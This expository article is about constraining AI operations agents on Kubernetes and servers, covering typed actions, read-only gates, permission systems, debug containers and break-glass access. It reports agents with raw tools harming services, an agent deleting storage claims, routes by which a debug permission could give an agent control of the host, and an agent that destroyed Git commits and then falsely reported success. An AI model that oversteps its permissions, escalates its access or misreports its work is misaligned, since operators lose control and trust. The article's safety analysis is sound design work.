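1. Ordinary code reads recent records of calls and works out which services must restart together, in what order, and which need their traffic moved elsewhere first.
2. Three agents running on GPT-4 diagnose the fault, plan a repair and review the plan. None of them can issue commands.
3. A small trusted program, which Bindschaedler calls a microkernel, checks the plan and carries it out. Nothing else can change the running system.

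A plan can contain only seven kinds of action, each with a declared effect type.

| Action | Effect type | What the trusted program can do if the plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | Restartable | Repeat the restart |
| Drain traffic from a service | Compensatable | Restore the traffic |
| Restore traffic | Reversible | Drain it again |
| Cut off calls to an unstable service | Reversible | Return to the default |
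| Limit the rate of requests | Reversible | Remove the limit |
| Change the number of copies | Reversible | Change it back by the same amount |
| Roll back a configuration | Compensatable | Put back the configuration it replaced |

A restartable action is safe to repeat. A reversible action has an inverse that the program can work out by itself, while a compensatable one needs a plan that includes a compensating action. An irreversible action, such as dropping a database table, cannot be undone. None of the seven actions is irreversible, so the operator's separate authorisation matters only for irreversible actions that a team adds.

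The effect types describe only how to recover from an action. Bindschaedler points out that a reversible action can still cause harm before the program reverses it. Classifying actions also takes judgement. Restarts are among the easy cases under the effect types, but GuardedAct gives them its lowest reversibility score.

If a plan breaks a rule, for example by restarting a service outside the affected group, the program rejects it and reports which rule it broke. The planning agent gets up to three attempts to correct the plan. The program also locks the services a plan touches so two repairs can't change the same one at once, and keeps a journal so it can finish or reverse a plan after a crash.

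### Harm in 27 of 30 incidents, and in none of 30

Bindschaedler counts an action as harmful if it makes the service more than 10% worse than in the minute before the agent first acted, for more than 30 seconds. He measures the delay that the slowest 1% of requests exceed, which should stay under 100 milliseconds, and the share of requests that fail, which should stay under 0.1%. The first five seconds after an action don't count, because even a good restart causes a brief disruption.

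He tested three arrangements in simulation and on a live demonstration social network with ten services, into which he injected faults.

| | Simulated incidents with harm (100 per arrangement) | Live incidents with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tools: kubectl, web requests and a command line | 77% | 27 of 30 |
| Seven typed actions, checked by the trusted program | 24% | 0 of 30 |
| The same, with an agent that reviews each plan | 4% | 0 of 50 |

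No harm occurred in thirty incidents, but the true rate of harm may not be zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 12%, compared with 74% to 98% for raw tools. These intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the difference. The direction of the difference also matches the GuardedAct experiment, where restricting a model to five kinds of action reduced collateral damage even without a simulation.

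The typed actions came with scope checks and automatic rollback, so the live result doesn't show how much the short list of actions contributed by itself. However, Bindschaedler reports that raising or lowering the numerical scope limits by 50% did not change the harm rates, which suggests that the list mattered more than the exact limits.

The simulation gives reason not to read too much into the zeros from the live tests. Its incidents used the structure of Alibaba's network, where one restart can disturb dozens of services, while the live application had only ten. A company with thousands of services should probably give more weight to the simulation's 24% than to the live 0%. However, the simulation isn't reliable either. Bindschaedler attributes its higher rates to worst-case assumptions about well-connected services, but the raw tools did less harm in simulation than in the live tests.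 He also calibrated its model of harm to the agents' behaviour, and he acknowledges that it needs more work to match real incidents.

The safer agent didn't make recovery much faster than Kubernetes' automatic restart. Services that receive traffic from outside recovered in 73.4 seconds with the agent and 75.1 without it. Some services behind them took about 23 seconds with the agent and about 10 without, because the language models took 13 seconds to run. The trusted program took a tenth of a second. These figures come from 15 incidents and an old model, and a faster model would narrow the gap. Still, if a restart fixes the fault and Kubernetes would restart the container anyway, the safest choice may be not to use the agent.

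### Both groups ran on Kubernetes

The agents with raw tools and the agents with typed actions worked on the same containers, in the same lightweight version of Kubernetes. The agents with raw tools caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents, so a declarative platform did not prevent harm by itself.

A defender of immutable infrastructure can fairly reply that this experiment didn't test it, because an agent that types kubectl commands bypasses the pipeline, the review and Git. A company that fully followed the practice would accept only changes made through Git, and some of those 27 harmful repairs would presumably have failed a test or a review.

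That is correct, but the agents that did no harm also bypassed Git, since restarting a service, limiting its requests and adding copies all change the running system directly. Both groups were therefore mutable in the terms of the thought experiment. The study compared broad permissions with narrow ones, and the harm disappeared under the narrow ones even though the changes did not go through a recorded path.

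The defender's reply is also a partial concession, because taking kubectl away from an agent limits its actions. If full immutable practice includes that limit, then some of its safety comes from the limit by definition, and the open question is how much the rest of the practice adds.

Testing this would require giving an agent broad authority inside the recorded path. Blended Labs did this by accident, and the Git record didn't prevent the outage but let the engineer end it quickly. This is only one case, but it matches the thought experiment's prediction for a company with immutable infrastructure and broad agent permissions.

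Davineni's editing experiment is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of broad and narrow authority inside Git. In it, naming a single field was more reliable than rewriting the whole file. A further test gave the narrow editor requests it ought to refuse, such as one for a field that didn't exist. It refused in every category except requests to change a value defined elsewhere in the file through an alias, where it changed the wrong line. But Davineni supplied the correct repair each time, so these results only cover mistakes in carrying out an edit. An agent that can only name a field can still give it a disastrous value, which the pipeline will then deliver to every server.

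*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which an agent can act without asking if the system either can undo the action or has limited its reach in advance. Editing a local file meets the first condition because the system keeps the old contents. A web request to a permitted address can meet the second, although nobody can undo it. If an action meets neither condition, the agent has to discuss it with a second model, and if they can't find a safer way to do the job, a human decides.

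Immutable infrastructure mostly helps undo an agent's mistakes, and only on servers. It can't reverse payments, sent emails or deleted backups, so the only protection there is to limit what the agent can do.

### AOI: read freely, write through a gate

Another way to limit an agent is to let it investigate freely and restrict only its changes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *AOI*. An "Observer" plans the work but never accesses the system directly. A "Probe" runs read-only commands, and an "Executor" makes changes using only commands that match one of 47 permitted patterns. A fourth component condenses the output for the Observer.

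AOI was tested on AIOpsLab, one of the benchmarks that STRATUS used. Of its 86 tasks, 73 require only a diagnosis and 13 require a repair.

| Model and system | All 86 tasks | Repair tasks solved (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the benchmark's basic agent | 14.7% | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini with STRATUS | 43.0% | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with AOI | 58.1% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the basic agent | 57.0% | 10 |

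Yang and colleagues conclude that safety limits can make an agent more capable, because it has to gather evidence before it changes anything. This is reasonable, but their results don't isolate that effect. STRATUS also keeps its detection and diagnosis agents read-only, so that restriction can't explain all of AOI's lead. AOI's memory and its method of condensing output may also contribute. On the repair tasks, switching to a stronger model helped more than switching to AOI.

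They also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to be a better Observer. On 63 tasks it hadn't trained on, its success rate rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 41.3%. On the seven repair tasks among them, its success rate stayed at 14.3%, compared with 57.1% for Sonnet. Better planning evidently didn't help when the Executor couldn't write the right command.

Newer agents may not need to be forced to inspect a system before changing it. In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents with unrestricted kubectl commands typically ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before first attempting a repair.

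AOI was evaluated on solved tasks rather than harm, so its results can't show whether the gate made it safer. One example in the paper, a hotel-booking application with the same kind of missing storage class that STRATUS repaired, gives some reason to doubt that it did. After restoring the storage class, the Executor deleted the databases' storage claims, which are requests to Kubernetes for disk space, so that Kubernetes would process them again. This was harmless because the claims had never received a disk. If they had, deleting them could have destroyed the data. The gate allows fewer actions than a command line does, but a gate that allows this command would not have protected PocketOS.

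### What a narrow interface lets through

The agents in Tian and colleagues' SRE-Marathon benchmark couldn't run raw commands either. They had 19 purpose-built tools, and a policy layer checked the target of each change, capped the number of changes per session and blocked forbidden operations. Four of the agents still did more harm than good with Kimi K2.5, though not with GPT-5.6 Luna.

This suggests that a list of typed actions doesn't eliminate harm. Part of the explanation may be that these tools allowed more than Bindschaedler's seven actions, including changes to configuration and source code. The agents also faced overlapping faults instead of one at a time. But both models used the same interface, so the improvement came from the model.

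Approving each action separately can also fail. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a service that has three machines and needs at least two. One agent gets permission to take the first machine out of service, and another gets permission to take out the second. Each request is reasonable at the time it is approved, but together they leave only one machine running, and the service goes down.

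KedgeFlow is designed to limit an agent to exactly what somebody approved. An agent with permission to drain a test machine can't use it on a production database or use it twice. In one test, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions produced exactly 82 successes. But when He and Yu deliberately set a lax policy, the system carried out a harmful action that the policy allowed. They also stress that KedgeFlow is useless if the agent can reach the same resource another way, such as with a forgotten password or an administrator's tool. They tested it only on a stand-in for a real target.

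### The comparison that is missing

The case for limits depends heavily on Bindschaedler's live experiment, which used GPT-4, a model from 2023, on two small applications handling about 30 requests per second. Today's agents should do less harm with raw tools than GPT-4 did, but they are still not reliably careful. In Ji and colleagues' tests, more recent agents with a command line overstepped in most of the runs in which they acted, though their instructions were often deliberately vague.

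The faults also suited the typed actions. Bindschaedler created them with Chaos Mesh, a tool that disrupts containers and networks from outside. Clark and colleagues criticise benchmarks built on such tools because the faults produce symptoms without an underlying defect to repair. An agent that can only restart services and redirect traffic is at little disadvantage in a test with no faulty code to fix.

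Bindschaedler's definition of harm is also a problem. At 30 requests per second, half a minute contains 900 requests, so a single failure in that time exceeds the 0.1% target. Yet the definition does not count a deleted backup, an open firewall port or a forgotten edit that causes trouble six months later. Immutable infrastructure is supposed to help with forgotten edits in particular, so this measure would have missed much of its benefit even if the study had included such infrastructure.

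No published experiment seems to cover all four environments. Such an experiment would need to give one current model the same faults in each environment and define "narrow" the same way throughout. For instance, the narrow agents could be limited to Bindschaedler's seven actions, which would take effect directly in the mutable environment and become tested commits in the immutable one. The researchers would compare the number of failed requests with that in a run with no agent, as Tian and colleagues did, and check after a month for lost data and leftover edits.

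Thirty incidents per environment are enough to distinguish a 90% harm rate from zero. To distinguish 10% from 20% with reasonable confidence, the researchers would need about 200 per environment, or 800 in total. This is feasible, since Bindschaedler ran at least 343 live incidents by himself. The most useful comparison would be between hand-edited servers with an agent limited to a few actions and replaceable servers with an agent allowed many, because a company that can't do everything at once has to decide whether to make its servers replaceable or limit its agent first.

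## What agents can no longer do, and the substitutes

Replacing servers and limiting the agent both take away abilities that administrators have relied on. An engineer with a command line on a live server can examine a misbehaving program, change a setting in seconds and try another value if the first doesn't help. If an agent can't do these things, customers may wait longer for a repair. Most of the lost abilities have substitutes, but some of these restore part of the access the team removed.

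### Looking inside a running program

Suppose one of our ten web servers is using more and more memory and its logs don't explain why. On an ordinary Linux server, an agent would log in, list the running processes and perhaps attach a debugger, which pauses a program and shows its memory. Many container images contain none of these tools, not even a shell (the program that accepts typed commands). Teams leave them out because a smaller image starts faster and gives attackers fewer tools to use.

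Removing the shell from a container can backfire. Google's *Introducing Ephemeral Containers* (2022) describes an engineer whose minimal image worked well until something went wrong. Without a shell, the engineer had to log in to the underlying machine as an administrator, which gave far more access than the job needed.

Kubernetes now offers ephemeral containers, which are temporary containers that join a running pod. Kubernetes' *KEP-277* (2019), the design document, describes the process roughly as follows:

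1. The agent asks Kubernetes to add a container to the pod and names an image that has the tools it needs.
2. Kubernetes checks the request against the team's permissions and admission rules.
3. The machine running the pod downloads the image and starts the new container, while the web service keeps running.
4. The agent connects to the new container's command line. If the two containers share a view of the running processes, the agent can read the service's files and, with enough privileges, attach a debugger.

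In one of the document's examples, an engineer runs a few commands and finds that one service can't reach another because the cluster's DNS isn't responding.

Kubernetes reserves no memory for the extra container. If the debugging tools push the pod over its limit, Kubernetes may shut the pod down. Our faulty server is already short of memory, so running these tools could destroy what the agent wanted to inspect.

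Debug containers aren't read-only either. In another of the document's examples, an engineer uses one to copy programs into the live service's files, an in-place change that Git doesn't record. According to Kubernetes' *Ephemeral Containers*, the default "admin" and "edit" roles don't include permission to add these containers, so someone has to grant it separately. On the platform described in the UK Ministry of Justice's *Ephemeral Containers*, a team has to get an access role merged first, preferably before an outage.

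If a program crashes as soon as it starts, the agent can instead copy the pod and have the copy open a shell in place of the program, as Kubernetes' *Debug Running Pods* explains. KodeKloud's *Kubernetes Troubleshooting for Application Developers* notes that the copy doesn't inherit the labels Kubernetes uses to direct traffic, so it receives no customer traffic. A memory leak that only customer traffic triggers won't appear in the copy.

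### Machines with no shell at all

Talos and Bottlerocket, two versions of Linux for running containers, also remove the shell from the host machine. Talos doesn't even contain the program that accepts remote logins. *How to SSH into Talos Linux*, by Talos's maker, Sidero Labs, lists the API requests that administrators use instead to view services, processes and network connections, fetch logs, or capture network traffic. A team can restrict an agent to some of these requests much more easily than it can restrict what the agent does on a command line.

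The Talos API still includes dangerous operations, and Sidero Labs instructs AI agents to be explicit about destructive commands such as "talosctl reset". It also tells them never to suggest remote logins, package managers or edits to files on a Talos machine, presumably because agents have learned from a great deal of ordinary Linux administration.

Bottlerocket's *Shell-less Host* describes two containers for administrators. On AWS, the control container is on by default and can make API calls. The admin container has much greater privileges and is off by default, but an administrator can turn it on through the control container. A team that gives an agent access to the control container should therefore check whether the agent can use it to gain access to the admin container.

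A fixed list of requests can't cover every fault. When a user proposed adding a debugging shell to Talos, a maintainer objected on GitHub that it would "absolutely be abused" and asked what the API was missing. In April 2026, Sidero Labs' *Talos 1.13.0* nevertheless introduced a privileged debug container. In the example in Sidero Labs' *talosctl debug*, an administrator uses the container to trace network packets and finds that a firewall rule is dropping them. To get readable results, the administrator first has to relax one of the machine's security settings, and somebody has to remember to restore it afterward.

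Even before that release, anyone with administrator rights in Kubernetes could start a pod that could read a Talos machine's files. Sidero Labs suggests using this method to recover lost Talos credentials, by reading the configuration of a machine that runs Kubernetes' own management programs and generating new credentials from it. An agent could do the same, so permission that seems to allow only debugging can give it control of the operating system.

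### A fix in 30 seconds or in 21 minutes

Suppose a service receives 500 requests per second and a wrong setting makes 20% of them fail. An agent could correct the setting on the live servers in 30 seconds. The pipeline needs 21 minutes: 1 for the commit, 6 for tests, 4 to build the image and 10 to release it in stages.

At 100 failures per second, customers lose 3,000 requests during the live edit and 126,000 while the pipeline runs. (If the staged release repairs the servers at a steady rate over its ten minutes, the second figure is about 96,000.)

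But the live edit may be wrong. Suppose a wrong edit makes every request fail for 20 minutes, until a person fixes both the new mistake and the old one. That adds 600,000 failed requests. If p is the chance that a live edit is wrong, and the pipeline never lets a bad fix through, the two routes break even when

3,000 + 600,000p = 126,000

which gives p = 20.5%. The live edit is better on average unless the agent gets more than about one in five wrong. If the pipeline catches only three quarters of the bad fixes and the rest do the same damage, the break-even rate rises to about 27%.

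The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Situation | Failed requests, correct live edit | Failed requests, slower route | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3,000 | 126,000 | 20.5% |
| The original fault affects only 1% of requests | 150 | 6,300 | 1.0% |
| A wrong edit causes a 130-minute outage | 3,000 | 126,000 | 3.2% |
| The slower route takes 11 minutes | 3,000 | 66,000 | 10.5% |
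| The slower route takes 35 minutes | 3,000 | 210,000 | 34.5% |

The last three rows use published times. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's November 2025 outage lasted about 130 minutes and its December outage about 25. Blended Labs recovered in about 11 minutes by reverting its agent's commit. The 35 minutes is the midpoint of the 30 to 40 minutes that PerfectScale's *kubectl debug Guide* (2026) mentions teams spending to rebuild and redeploy images just to add debugging tools. That is a vendor's anecdote about debugging, not repair, and good figures for emergency fixes are hard to find.

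For a severe fault with an obvious remedy, sending every repair through the full pipeline probably does customers more harm than it prevents. For a mild fault, the agent should usually wait for the pipeline. Nobody has measured p as this example defines it. The best agent in Clark and colleagues' tests left 21.5% of faults unrepaired, but a failed repair doesn't necessarily take down the whole service.

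Teams can respond to some faults without waiting for a new image. If a recent release caused the fault, the pipeline can redeploy the old image without building or testing it again. A few approved actions, such as restarting a service or limiting its requests, can take effect within seconds once the language model has chosen one.

For anything else, a team can allow a short-lived login. The agent receives a credential that works on one server and expires after, say, 15 minutes, and a system outside the server logs each command. Ordinary code then starts a clean replacement and shuts down the edited server, much as Fowler's team marked changed servers for disposal. The permanent fix takes 21 minutes to get through our pipeline, so a replacement started after 15 minutes would use the old image and the fault would return. The team should therefore start the replacement only once the fix is released.

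### Trying one value after another

Some settings are hard to choose without experimenting. Suppose the web service depends on a supplier that sometimes replies slowly, and an agent has to decide how long to wait before giving up. One second cuts off too many good replies, and nine seconds ties up the servers. The agent could try five seconds, then three or seven, halving the range each time until the third try leaves a one-second range. If each try takes 30 seconds to apply and a minute to watch, the search takes four and a half minutes, compared with over an hour through the pipeline.

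The agent could build several images at once, each with a different value, and test them side by side, which takes one pass through the pipeline instead of three. It could also experiment in a copy, but the copy would need a supplier that is slow in the same way. Bell warns that dry runs don't catch everything either, and that finished code doesn't show whether the agent's role has the right permissions, whether the network connects, or whether the change will conflict with something that already exists.

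If the team puts the waiting time in a live registry, the agent can again try values quickly, but it tries them on real customers and without the pipeline's tests. That may be acceptable for a setting with safe upper and lower limits, which ordinary code can enforce.

### Keeping the failed machine

Suppose one web server starts showing customers each other's orders. The agent deletes its container, Kubernetes starts another, and the problem stops. But deleting the container also erases its memory, which may have held the only evidence of whether a rare bug or an attacker was responsible.

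The agent could have taken the container out of traffic instead. Kubernetes sends a service's requests to pods that carry a particular label and are ready to receive them. If the agent removes the label, new requests go to other pods. If the Deployment uses the same label to count its copies, Kubernetes counts only nine and starts a tenth. Service to customers recovers about as quickly as it would have after a deletion, and the faulty pod stays available for study.

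A fault that depends on traffic may disappear once the pod stops receiving it. An attacker in the pod may still be able to reach other services, so the team has to cut the pod's other network connections as well. Each pod the team keeps also uses memory that a working pod could use.

Before replacing a virtual machine, the team can take a snapshot of its disk and attach the snapshot to another machine later. The snapshot preserves files and logs but not memory, which the team has to dump separately while the machine is still running. For Talos, Cozystack has a tool that can copy data off a machine and save debugging information about the cluster. If a container has already crashed, Kubernetes can show the log from its previous run, though the log may not include the cause.

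Regular replacement also removes evidence before anyone knows it is needed. It removes an intruder's changes, but also the traces of how the intruder got in. Servers therefore have to send their logs elsewhere as they run. When an agent replaces a server because of a fault, ordinary code should save the evidence first, so that the agent can't skip this step to clear the alarm sooner.

### Repairing data by hand

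Version 43 of a shop's software stores some prices in cents instead of dollars, so a $20 order appears as $2,000. The team returns to version 42, but 300 orders are still wrong. An engineer with access to the database could divide those prices by 100 with one command. After incidents like the one at PocketOS, a team may well have removed its agent's access.

The agent can write a repair script instead, which a person reviews and the pipeline runs:

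1. It selects the affected orders and stops unless there are exactly 300.
2. It copies the old prices to a separate table.
3. It corrects the prices and marks the orders as repaired in a single database transaction, so that all of this happens or none of it does.

The mark matters because pipelines often retry jobs. If the script succeeds but the connection drops before the pipeline receives the result, a second run without the mark would turn $20 into 20 cents.

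Selecting the orders to correct is harder. If versions 42 and 43 were running side by side, an order for $2,000 might be a $20 order that version 43 mispriced or a real $2,000 order from version 42. Unless the database records which version took each order, somebody has to compare the doubtful orders with payment records. The script also can't undo what happened before the correction. If the shop has already charged a customer $2,000 for a $20 order, she needs a refund as well as a corrected price.

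An agent with a debug container in the database's pod might try to do the work from there. Kubernetes' design document warns against a similar use, backing up a production database, because the backup may never finish and could get the pod shut down.

### When the pipeline is what has broken

Each of these routes depends on another system, whether Git, the image registry or the login system. Talos partly addresses this by letting an administrator send a debugging image directly to a machine that can't reach the registry. But larger failures can cut a company off from all its tools at once.

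That happened to Facebook on 4 October 2021, when engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the network between its data centres (Facebook, 2021). The command disconnected all the data centres. An audit tool should have stopped it, but the tool had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the announcements that let the rest of the internet find the servers.

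Facebook's engineers had lost their normal network access, their backup network and many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Krebs on Security (2021) relays a second-hand account that the faulty update prevented staff, most of whom were working remotely, from reversing it. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where strict security made it slow to get in and make changes. The outage lasted from about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time until the evening, according to Communications of the ACM.

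Neither AI nor server images caused this lockout, but a company that routes every repair through one pipeline can lock itself out in the same way. Break-glass access provides a backup way in, but only if it doesn't depend on the systems it is meant to restore.

Companies disagree about how many people should have emergency access. Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare disaster. Cloudflare widened emergency access after its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both of its 2025 outages. Its emergency routes had been open to only a handful of people and covered few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using such routes in a drill on 7 April 2026.

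### Should an agent hold the spare key?

The main argument for giving the agent an emergency key is speed. Outages happen at night, and our example service loses 100 requests every second it is down. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the choice Microsoft faced with Azure SRE Agent. Human review limits what the agent can do alone, while credentials that are always valid increase the risk. Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the software that runs it. By extension, that software could release one emergency operation at a time without ever giving the agent the key.

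The opposing argument starts from how agents differ from other automation. INNOQ's *Der Agent übernimmt den Betrieb* (2026) points out that scheduled jobs and pipelines have had broad rights on servers for years and hardly anyone worries about them. A team that gives a scheduled job an emergency password knows what the job will do with it. An agent, however, decides for itself how to solve a problem, so the team can be less sure how it will use the password.

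An agent can't easily earn this kind of trust either. In KubeFM's *Trusting AI Agents in Production* (2026), Andrew Lee of the vendor NeuBird argues that agents should prove themselves on narrow, repeatable tasks before they carry out repairs. But emergencies that call for break-glass access are rare and differ from one another, so even an agent with a long and excellent record may have no experience of them. Bell adds that benchmarks don't distinguish well between kinds of failure, since an agent that declines because it isn't confident fails the task, just like one that destroys the repository. If developers train agents on tests like these, the agents may learn to act when they should stop.

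People misuse emergency access too. Sidero Labs' *To SSH is human, but that doesn’t mean we should* describes how its writer told a team not to log in to servers by hand, and then everyone, including the writer, did it anyway because it was quick. Sidero Labs sells the alternative to manual logins, but the story is believable. An agent that can declare an emergency by itself could end up using emergency access routinely.

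The Facebook outage also weakens the case for speed. An operations agent running inside Facebook's network, or relying on a model outside it, would probably have lost its connection. It then could not have used break-glass access, even though this kind of outage best justifies granting it.

I think a person should control access to live edits, while the agent diagnoses the fault and prepares the command. In the timing example, waiting three minutes for a person to wake up and approve a live edit adds 18,000 failed requests to the original 3,000, but the total is still a sixth of the failures when the fix goes through the pipeline. For faults that can't wait three minutes, the team can prepare one or two fixed responses, such as returning to the last good image, and let the agent trigger them.

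### What agents gain from written descriptions

Agents also benefit when a company describes its systems in text, because language models are very good at reading and editing it. For example, an agent can check a connection cap like the one that overloaded our database before anybody deploys it. The agent can read the descriptions to find every service that uses the database, add up their caps and see whether the total exceeds the database's limit, provided that somebody has written that limit down. If the settings existed only on the servers, the agent would have to log in to each one first.

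Agents can also check every proposed change against rules that people wrote after earlier failures. Cloudflare keeps a set of mandatory engineering rules, and AI reviewers flag code that seems to break them for people to examine more closely. One rule restricts a shortcut in the programming language Rust that crashes a program when something unexpected happens, which is how the November 2025 outage spread. Cloudflare believes its rules would have stopped both of that year's outages at review, though this is easier to say afterwards because the company wrote the rules with those outages in mind.

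Toolmakers are also adapting. On Infrastructure as Code, Morris lists packages of instructions from HashiCorp and Pulumi that help agents write and reorganise infrastructure code, and newer tools such as Swamp, which its makers designed for agents from the start. He expects infrastructure specialists to spend their time "designing the loop, not being the loop", which means building the checks and workflows instead of carrying out each change. Bell, who is wary of agents, rates the infrastructure code they write in a sandbox as expert-level.

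His slides also show how an agent can damage the written record. He wanted to remove a file called .env, which typically holds passwords, from a project's Git history. The agent used a tool that rewrites the history, then reported success. But the file was still there and the commits were gone, and he lost several days of demonstration work. The agent had probably left out an option, without which the tool keeps only the named file and discards everything else. A team that relies on Git to undo its agent's mistakes should stop the agent from rewriting shared history and keep a second copy of the repository where the agent can't reach it.
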